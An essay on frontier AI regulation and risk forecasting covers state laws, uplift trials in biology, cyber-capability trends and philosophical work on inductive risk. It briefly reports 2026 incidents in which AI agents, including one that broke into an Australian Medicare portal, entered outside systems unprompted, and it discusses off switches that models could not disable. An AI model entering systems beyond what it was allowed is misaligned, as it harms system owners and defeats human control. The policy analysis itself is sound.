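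Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but necessary. Legislators should first state a rule's purpose, then choose a measure that suits it, and allow both the measure and the threshold number to be changed later. SB 53 partly does this by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the Legislature enacts them.

The alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. Much of the danger depends on company-wide practices, such as how well a developer guards its models against theft, how it uses them internally before release, and whether its staff can report problems. A company-wide duty covers all of these, and a developer cannot escape it by keeping one training run just below a threshold. American banking law works this way, supervising banks more strictly if they have at least $250 billion in assets.

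The state laws combine the two methods. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above the compute threshold, but most duties apply only if its revenue also exceeds $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains for Illinois. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but not of how dangerous its models are. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product to sell could train one of the most capable models in the world and avoid most of the duties.

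### Tightening the rules in late 2026

Australia made its proposal after an OpenAI agent broke into a health department's Medicare portal. The incident established that an agent can break into a public system when no user intended it to. The government could therefore answer the common objection that nobody has shown the danger behind frontier rules to be real.

A single incident is only weak evidence of how often such incidents will happen. If one occurs in a year of observation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40 years to five or six a year. The incident also provides little evidence about the deliberate attacks that most frontier rules address. A government that reacts to an incident has to choose its response under public pressure, which it would avoid by fixing a trigger in advance.

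Anthropic's draft bill, also from late 2026, comes closer to such a trigger. Outside evaluators would examine a developer's models, and their findings could lead a court to order a pause. This would separate the people who measure a danger from those who decide what to do about it. The judge would still have to decide how much proof to require for a pause, and the earlier cases suggest that courts demand more proof for more severe measures. A court may also take longer to act than a developer takes to release a model.

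California may tighten its rules less than two years after passing them. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, describes recommendations that the governor sent to the legislature in the autumn. Under these recommendations, the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could limit how much computing power a company devotes to AI research done by AI systems. Independent evaluators would continuously oversee every major AI company, and companies would have to build off switches that their own models could not disable.

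None of this is law yet, and Wiblin is campaigning for it. But the recommendations are some evidence that a disclosure law need not replace stronger measures. A developer that accepted SB 53 as a modest compromise could also cite them as evidence that light rules soon lead to burdensome ones. That complaint would be weaker if SB 53 had specified which findings would justify a shutdown power, because the developer would have known the terms when it accepted the law.

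Wiblin also thinks that AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027, and that any limits must be in place within three to nine months. If he is right, Illinois's first audits, in 2028, will come too late to inform those limits. His forecast is as contested as any in this field, but a plan to learn first and tighten later also depends on a forecast that the evidence will arrive before the harm does.

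### Who acts on what companies disclose

Publishing a safety framework makes a model safer only if someone reads it, notices a weakness and can act on it. A regulator can impose a penalty, customers can choose a different model, and insurers can charge more.

There is some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour, including the emissions studies that the Ninth Circuit credited. But emissions are measured in tonnes, so readers can compare them across companies and years. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because they are long documents in which each company defines its own dangers and tests. Few hospital patients or software customers could tell a good framework from a bad one.

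California itself has limited power to act. It can fine a developer up to $1 million, according to Eastgate Software (2026). That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and a much smaller share for the largest. California can impose the fine when a developer breaks the disclosure rules or its own published framework, but not for releasing a dangerous model that the framework allowed.

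Illinois's audits have the same limit. The law firm Akerman calls the statute "intentionally modest" because the auditor verifies that a developer has complied with its own policies. A developer with weak policies can pass, and it may even have a reason to weaken them, because a company that runs nine tests has broken its framework if it promised ten but not if it promised five. The audits could therefore make developers' commitments more reliable but also weaker.

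A defender of these laws can reply that outsiders will see the weaker promises and judge them. That depends on how much detail a framework must contain, which Ziosi lists among the choices California still has to make. The report also says that the state needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents, and that it should not stop at SB 53. The report comes from people close to the original design, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and has since joined Anthropic, so their admission that the law is incomplete is more persuasive than their praise for it.

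The largest gap is that none of the three state laws specifies a finding that would automatically bring in stricter duties. For now, to tighten the rules, legislators will have to read the reports, agree on what they mean and pass a new statute, with companies lobbying at each stage.

### Where to put the trigger

Suppose a legislature fills that gap by requiring stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 25 of 100 attempts at a standard hacking task. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach 25 by chance about 13% of the time. One with a true rate of 30% would fall short about 11% of the time. With 400 attempts and the threshold still at 25%, both error rates would drop to about 1%.

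More attempts improve the measurement, but they cannot show that the trigger should be 25% rather than 15%. Choosing the number is still a value judgement, even though the rule will later look automatic. The advantage of a preset trigger is that the legislature makes this judgement once, in public, before anyone knows which company it will affect. But developers will also know the number, and may tune a model or its test conditions to score just below it.

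Companies already use their own triggers. For example, under Anthropic's policy in early 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bommasani and colleagues report that in May 2025 the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. It had not established that the model had this capability. The wording of a trigger therefore matters. Even with the same tests and the same cutoff, an uncertain result may require safeguards under a rule that applies when danger cannot be ruled out, but not under one that requires proof of danger.

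An if-then rule therefore moves the dispute over the burden of proof to an earlier date, when people may find it easier to compromise because they still expect different results.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari use a game-theoretic model to challenge an assumption that supporters of cheap early rules often make, that a weak rule is better than none. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can spend money to improve the product's safety and performance, and they share the revenue under terms agreed beforehand. The regulator moves first by setting a minimum safety level for one or both.

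A weak minimum can backfire if it applies only to the specialist. In an invented example, the developer brings safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist raises it to 8 when there is no rule. The developer goes to 6 because, if it stopped at 3, the specialist would stop at 5 and the product would earn less. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 7, the developer can stop at 3 because the specialist must make up the difference, and the finished product ends at 7 instead of 8.

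In the same model, however, when suitable standards apply to both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, and both safety and performance can be higher than with no rule. Both companies may even earn more, because the rule makes each keep a promise it could not credibly make on its own.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single quantity the companies and the regulator can observe, that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply, and that the companies understand each other's incentives and respond to them exactly. A frontier regulator has almost none of this knowledge, which is why it wants disclosure. The model shows that a weak standard can lower safety and gives a plausible reason, but it cannot show how often this happens.

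The finding also doesn't apply directly to SB 53, which regulates developers and mostly requires them to publish information. It is a bigger problem for proposals, like Howell's, to regulate particular uses and leave general-purpose models alone. If a state set a low safety standard for hospitals that use AI and none for the companies that supply it, the suppliers might do less safety work and leave more of it to the hospitals.

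## How well forecasts of AI misuse have held up

A plan to tighten rules as evidence arrives works only if the evidence can show which forecasts were wrong. For AI misuse, that depends on what the forecast is about. Capability forecasts are about what a model will be able to do, such as find a flaw in a program, and researchers can check them by testing the model. Uplift forecasts are about how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Researchers can check these by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing the results. Harm forecasts are about deaths and damage, and the only direct way to check them is to wait, count the events and find out whether AI contributed.

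A forecaster can be right about a model's capability but wrong about how much it helps beginners or how many of them want to cause harm. A model may answer questions about laboratory work better than most scientists and still be little help to a beginner in the lab, and most beginners don't want to hurt anyone.

### Capability forecasts and the speed of AI progress

In 2022, 169 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and subject experts took part in the tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that later occurred.

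| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unexpected jump in AI research could have caused all four forecasts to miss in the same direction, so they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent misses would be. But a regulator who relied on either group would have prepared for less capable models than the ones that arrived.

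The participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups had nearly the same accuracy across all the resolved questions.

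Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

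Forecasts in a study of biological risk were further off. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various abilities. Most expected it to take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

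That result partly reflects when people checked the forecasts. If someone predicts that AI will do something in 2031, and it does so in 2025, the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2031 was too fast until that year has passed. The study covered 13 possible AI capabilities, and some of those not yet achieved may arrive later than the participants expected. The tournament's results do not have this problem, because its resolved questions had fixed dates.

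### Cyber trends that changed within months

If forecasters rarely beat a trend line, a regulator might use the trend line instead of their forecasts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to revise its own trend line for the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

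In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. The revision makes a large difference to planning, because doubling every 8 months gives an eightfold increase over two years, while doubling every 4.7 months gives an increase of about 34 times.

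The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by the firm Lyptus Research that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a success rate of 50%, so its figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's. Both organisations found that growth was rapid and had sped up.

AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests can hardly show the limits of what those models can do. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, so its results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

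Capability tests can also overstate the risk of misuse. In AISI's larger simulations, a version of Mythos Preview completed attacks on two small company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. But the networks had no active defences, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how such abilities would work against real, defended systems.

The version of Mythos Preview that completed both attacks was also newer than the one AISI first tested. A rule that required one test per model, such as the cyberattack test described earlier, could miss such an improvement if the developer kept training the model after the test.

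### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of uplift. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than for an ordinary user.

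The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that its results are consistent with very different effects. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

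Some results suggested that AI helped. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but it can't show whether they helped a little.

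The effect is much larger on tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

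The two studies may differ because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice, or because the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to investigate these explanations. For one task, the original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had worked out what to use but only 12 had then succeeded, so poor practical skill looked like the main problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started the practical step with a workable plan. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at that step was 41%.

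Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

The delay is hard to avoid. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. This would work for a model whose developer can strengthen its safeguards after release, but the results would come too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

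### What forecasters expected from the trial

The trial also provided a rare test of forecasts about uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the core sequence.

| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
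| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People who had underestimated how well the models would do on tests overestimated how well beginners would do with the models' help. Chance is unlikely to explain the second error. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, only about 1 trial in 280 would have produced four or fewer successes among 77 people.

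The forecasts look better as ratios than as percentage-point gains. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, and the trial does not rule that out. But the overall medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the trial. By a rough calculation, its results would be very unlikely if the true gain were more than about 7 points. Whether the ratio or the percentage-point gain matters more depends on the threat. A doubling from 5% to 10% would be a small gain in percentage points, but it could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

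The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although a group of 17 is too small to prove much. In the 2022 tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions. Regulators therefore cannot rely on any single group for every kind of forecast.

### Harm forecasts and the events they describe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts under slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

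| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these figures, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is about 12 times higher if progress is rapid. Errors in forecasts of AI capability, which have been large, therefore carry over into forecasts of harm.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not always less worried than experts, although their 2022 estimate of extinction risk was low. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031. Together these answers imply a roughly 15% to 18% chance of the event by 2031, when people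 will be able to compare the forecast with what happened.

The lower limit of 50 deaths is close to the one in California's statute, but perhaps few of the events forecasters had in mind would count as misuse. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

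Another 2026 survey, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, seems far more alarming, but it used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The 272 experts surveyed judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took further measures. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, far below the 10% in the institute's question.

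The two surveys also summarised answers differently, with the MIT team reporting means and the institute reporting medians. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. An official could quote either survey accurately and still badly mislead an audience about how much experts disagree.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Williams and colleagues tried to connect AI capability with harm. Their median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched the best team on the virology test.

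That condition was soon met, but the forecast hardly changed. When Parry and colleagues later asked their 77 forecasters about an outbreak in 2028 causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels had different members. Still, it suggests that the experts may have overestimated how much a test result would change their minds, or that people find the result less alarming when they see it than when they imagine it.

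The laboratory trial slightly lowered the median estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing its results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the panel gave a median estimate of 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought uplift mattered, but they did not expect a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to produce a fivefold increase in outbreaks.

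Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out a more general flaw in conditional forecasts, which is that they don't necessarily show what causes what, though people usually want to know that. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% need not measure the harm done by a model that can pass a virology test, because if AI passes the test early, it is probably also advancing quickly in other ways.

The same caution applies to forecasts of what safeguards would achieve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if developers also made their models harder to trick and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If 100,000 deaths are again valued at $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points would be worth $8.5 billion a year. But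 the calculation assumes that half of non-experts succeed, while only about 5% of the trial's AI group completed a simpler set of tasks. The estimate is useful for planning for that scenario, but it should not appear in an analysis of current conditions.

### Why ten quiet years would settle little

Suppose one official believes that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% and another believes it is 1.5%. If the risk stays constant, the chance of ten years without one is about 97% (0.997¹⁰) at the lower figure and about 86% (0.985¹⁰) at the higher. Both officials should expect a decade without such an epidemic, so getting one is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would end that decade about 53% confident in the lower one. They would need nearly 250 years without an epidemic to favour it by 20 to 1.

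An epidemic would be more informative, since it would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1. But Parry and colleagues count accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, so an epidemic would not by itself show that anyone had misused AI. Investigators would have to find the person responsible and work out what the model had contributed.

The assumption of constant risk is also generous, because models and defences both change within months. Few or no misuse incidents in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about the risk from models in 2031. A safety rule in force during those years would make the record even harder to interpret.

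In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risk. Those who were right about 2024 were not consistently more or less worried about 2100, so short-run accuracy is not a guide to whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

### Cybercrime records and the agent incidents of 2026

Smaller, more frequent harms are easier to count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported by the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. Anyone will be able to check the 2026 forecasts when the FBI publishes its total for that year.

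Losses doubled in three years. At that pace, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, more than the median expert expects even under rapid progress. Two years of data are weak evidence of a trend, but the experts are predicting a slowdown, and the tournament gave no reason to think they forecast more accurately than a trend line.

These records still do not measure AI misuse, because the total includes crimes that involve no AI, and victims may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled them. The figures support a claim that cybercrime is growing fast, but they can't show what share of that growth a safety rule for frontier models would prevent.

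In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered outside systems, including the Australian Medicare portal, without being told to. These unauthorised acts by models should be counted separately from misuse, but they add some evidence about capability, because AISI's tests on simulated networks could not show that models can get into real systems.

The rule a government should adopt also depends on whether it wants to prevent misuse or unauthorised acts by an AI agent. Checking customers' identities might deter an attacker, but it would not stop an agent that acts without instructions. Tighter control of a developer's own test systems might stop such an agent, though it might have no effect on attackers.

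### Which forecasts can support a rule

Regulators can rely most on capability forecasts, provided the forecasts look only a year or two ahead. These forecasts have often been wrong, but tests reveal the errors quickly, and for AI the errors have mostly been in the same direction. A regulator can allow for that by reviewing a rule early and by tying duties to what a model can do instead of to a predicted date. A duty triggered by a test score will apply in time whether a model reaches that score in 2027 or 2031, as long as the test still works on stronger models.

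Measured uplift can justify a safeguard against the kind of help that researchers studied, as long as the models in use resemble the ones they tested. In late 2025, the laboratory trial would have been a good reason to doubt that AI let beginners do advanced virology. It is poor evidence either way about the models on sale in December 2026. A regulator who relies on uplift therefore needs to fund new trials, which at $1.9 million each cost little compared with most of the rules they would inform.

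Harm forecasts cannot support an argument that depends on one exact number. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep forecasts of extinction out of policy, but a range of harm forecasts can still be useful in a break-even analysis. The $50 million testing rule described earlier pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.005 percentage points. At the panel's median risk of 0.3%, it would have to prevent 1 in 60 of the outbreaks that Parry and colleagues asked about. At 1%, the panel's 75th percentile, it would have to prevent 1 in 200. The bottom quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, so on their forecasts the rule could at best break even, and only if it prevented every outbreak.

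## Whether a forecast can be free of value judgements

When forecasters give a regulator a probability, such as 0.3% for a deadly outbreak in 2028, they seem to supply the facts and leave the values to her. Philosophers of science have disputed since the 1950s whether experts can divide the work like this. Supporters of the value-free ideal think experts should try. Under this ideal, scientists may not justify their findings by moral or political values, but they may rely on values that serve knowledge itself, such as reliability. The main objection is based on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, where each error has its own harmful consequences.

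### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". A chemist should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but an inspector can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

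Rudner argued that even a scientist with no biases could not keep value judgements out of her work, because she would still have to decide when she had enough evidence. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked the question in that form. He thought the usual arguments against value-free science were too weak. Critics had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring personal biases to their work, but defenders could reply that choosing a problem comes before the research and that scientists should try to correct their biases.

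Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who act on the report weigh the possible errors. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys. If a scientist accepted that the batch was safe, she would apply the same standard of proof to both decisions, and that standard would be wrong for at least one of them. If she reported a 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination, the doctor could reject the batch and the vet could use it.

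Jeffrey's point is stronger for a frontier model than for a batch of vaccine, because the model has many more uses. The same estimate of how much a model helps attackers could matter to a hospital deciding whether to update its software this week and to a legislature considering a ban, but no single verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" would suit both.

### Two regulators with the same forecast

Jeffrey assumed that a rational person chooses the option with the best expected result. This gives a simple rule for acting on a forecast. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of adopting a needless rule, and M the cost of missing a real danger, meaning the harm the rule would have prevented minus the cost of the rule. Adopting the rule has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and going without it has an expected cost of pM. The regulator should therefore adopt the rule if pM is greater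 than (1 − p)F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose two regulators both accept a forecast of 5%. They also agree on how many people an attack would hurt and what the rule would cost developers, but they differ on how bad those outcomes are. The table gives expected costs in units of F.

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| A missed danger compared with a needless rule | 99 times as bad | 9 times as bad |
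| Threshold for acting | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of adopting the rule | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of going without it | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Decision | Adopt | Do not adopt |

Neither regulator has made a factual error, and neither could persuade the other by citing the forecast. New evidence could still end their disagreement. Both would adopt the rule if the forecast rose to 20%, and neither would if it fell to 0.5%. Their different values affect the decision only while the forecast is between 1% and 10%.

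### How low a probability deserves attention

The threshold falls as M grows relative to F, so a regulator should act on a smaller probability when the danger is worse. Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, complains that even well-qualified commentators forget this when they discuss AI. He mainly criticises an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" because AI poses risks today. Price replies that dismissing a possible catastrophe requires much stronger evidence than taking it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than a false alarm.

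Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 per launch. Price suggests commercial flying as a better standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

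The comparison with aviation is hard to apply because AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A limit of 1 in 10 million per model would allow far more total risk than the same limit for the whole century.

Price also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed it could do enough harm. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". He answers that regulators have to rely on experts to sort credible warnings from the rest, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The second answer will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody has good grounds for those probabilities.

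The principle is most convincing as a reason to investigate. Suppose a danger would cause $1 billion of harm, and either a $1 million study or a $500 million ban would avert it. The study is worthwhile if the danger is more than 0.1% likely, but the ban is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely. Price also notes that criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Opponents of a ban could use the same example, since they think restricting people without good evidence is a serious wrong. His principle therefore doesn't determine which mistake is worse.

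### Whether a probability is also a judgement

In 1953, Rudner had already anticipated Jeffrey's proposal and objected to it. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted a second hypothesis, that the first has probability p. She must therefore decide whether she has enough evidence for the second hypothesis, which again depends on how serious a mistake would be.

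Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he called Rudner's objection one of the most serious against his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his account looks little like real science. Textbooks on electricity, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving each a probability.

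Jeffrey's reply works fairly well for an individual's beliefs. Someone who would bet at odds of 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold has a degree of belief, and need not have reached any further conclusion about the ice. The reply works less well for official advice. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Katie Steele (2012) accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but tries to repair it for scientists who advise governments. Part of her repair is that a scientist can believe something privately without acting on it, whereas giving a minister a number is an action with consequences, and the scientist has to decide whether the number is good enough to give.

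Steele also generalises Rudner's assumption about how scientists must report their results. Advisers often have to fit their views into a scale that someone else designed. The European Code of Practice, for example, lets companies estimate a risk with a label such as "moderate". Suppose a scale calls anything below 5% "low", and an evaluator thinks the chance of serious misuse is between 3% and 6%. She risks wrongly reassuring people if she chooses "low" and wrongly alarming them if she chooses "moderate". The scale also suits some users better than others. Regulator B, whose threshold is 10%, learns from "low" that she need not act, but Regulator A can't tell whether the forecast is above or below her 1% threshold.

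### Values inside the research

Rudner and Jeffrey mostly discussed what scientists should do with a hypothesis at the end of their work. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the same problem arises earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. A regulator who sees only the final probability cannot weigh the errors that scientists risked in those choices.

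Her main case is research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and counted the tumours. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of female rats' livers. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the paper industry commissioned seven experts, who could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote.

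Pathologists have to classify even borderline slides. If they call every doubtful growth harmless, they will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and if they call every one cancerous, they may cause needlessly strict regulation. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally prevent pathologists from favouring either result, but here it could not do so completely, because rats on the two higher doses had other liver damage that the pathologists would recognise.

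How scientists interpreted the results mattered even more. Some assumed dioxin was harmless below a certain dose, while others assumed the risk shrank with the dose but never disappeared. The study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

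The laboratory trial with beginners involved a similar choice. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if an effect that large would occur by chance less than about 1 time in 20. The trial was far more likely to miss a doubling in the odds of success than to produce a false alarm. An official who repeated "no significant difference" without mentioning this would pass on a standard of proof that suits people who worry more about false alarms than about missed effects.

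Douglas accepts that values sometimes don't matter, because scientists can ignore the wider consequences of an error that is very unlikely or would affect nobody outside the field. She rejects the view that only the users of research should think about the harm its errors may cause. People treat scientists as authorities, so she thinks scientists share the ordinary duty to consider the predictable results of their mistakes.

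The philosopher Eric Winsberg has made a related argument about computer models, mainly in climate science. Researchers build these models over many years and repeatedly choose what to represent most accurately, such as temperature or rainfall. Their priorities affect what the models predict well, and therefore the probabilities that later researchers derive from them. Nobody can remove the influence of all those past choices, because nobody can list them all.

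Forecasts of AI capability are usually simpler than climate models, but they involve similar choices. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, while Lyptus Research uses 50%. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care little about either figure, because one success in twenty could be enough. A hospital relying on a model for its defence may need a success rate well above 80%. Each threshold is legitimate, and the choice depends partly on whose problem the researchers consider most important.

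### Betz's hedged advice

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, agrees that values would enter if advisers had to give definite answers, but denies that advisers must do so. He defends the ideal on democratic grounds, arguing that elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5% but tells the two regulators it is 12%, to be on the safe side. Regulator B would then adopt a rule she would have rejected had she been told 5%, without knowing that the forecaster's values had replaced hers.

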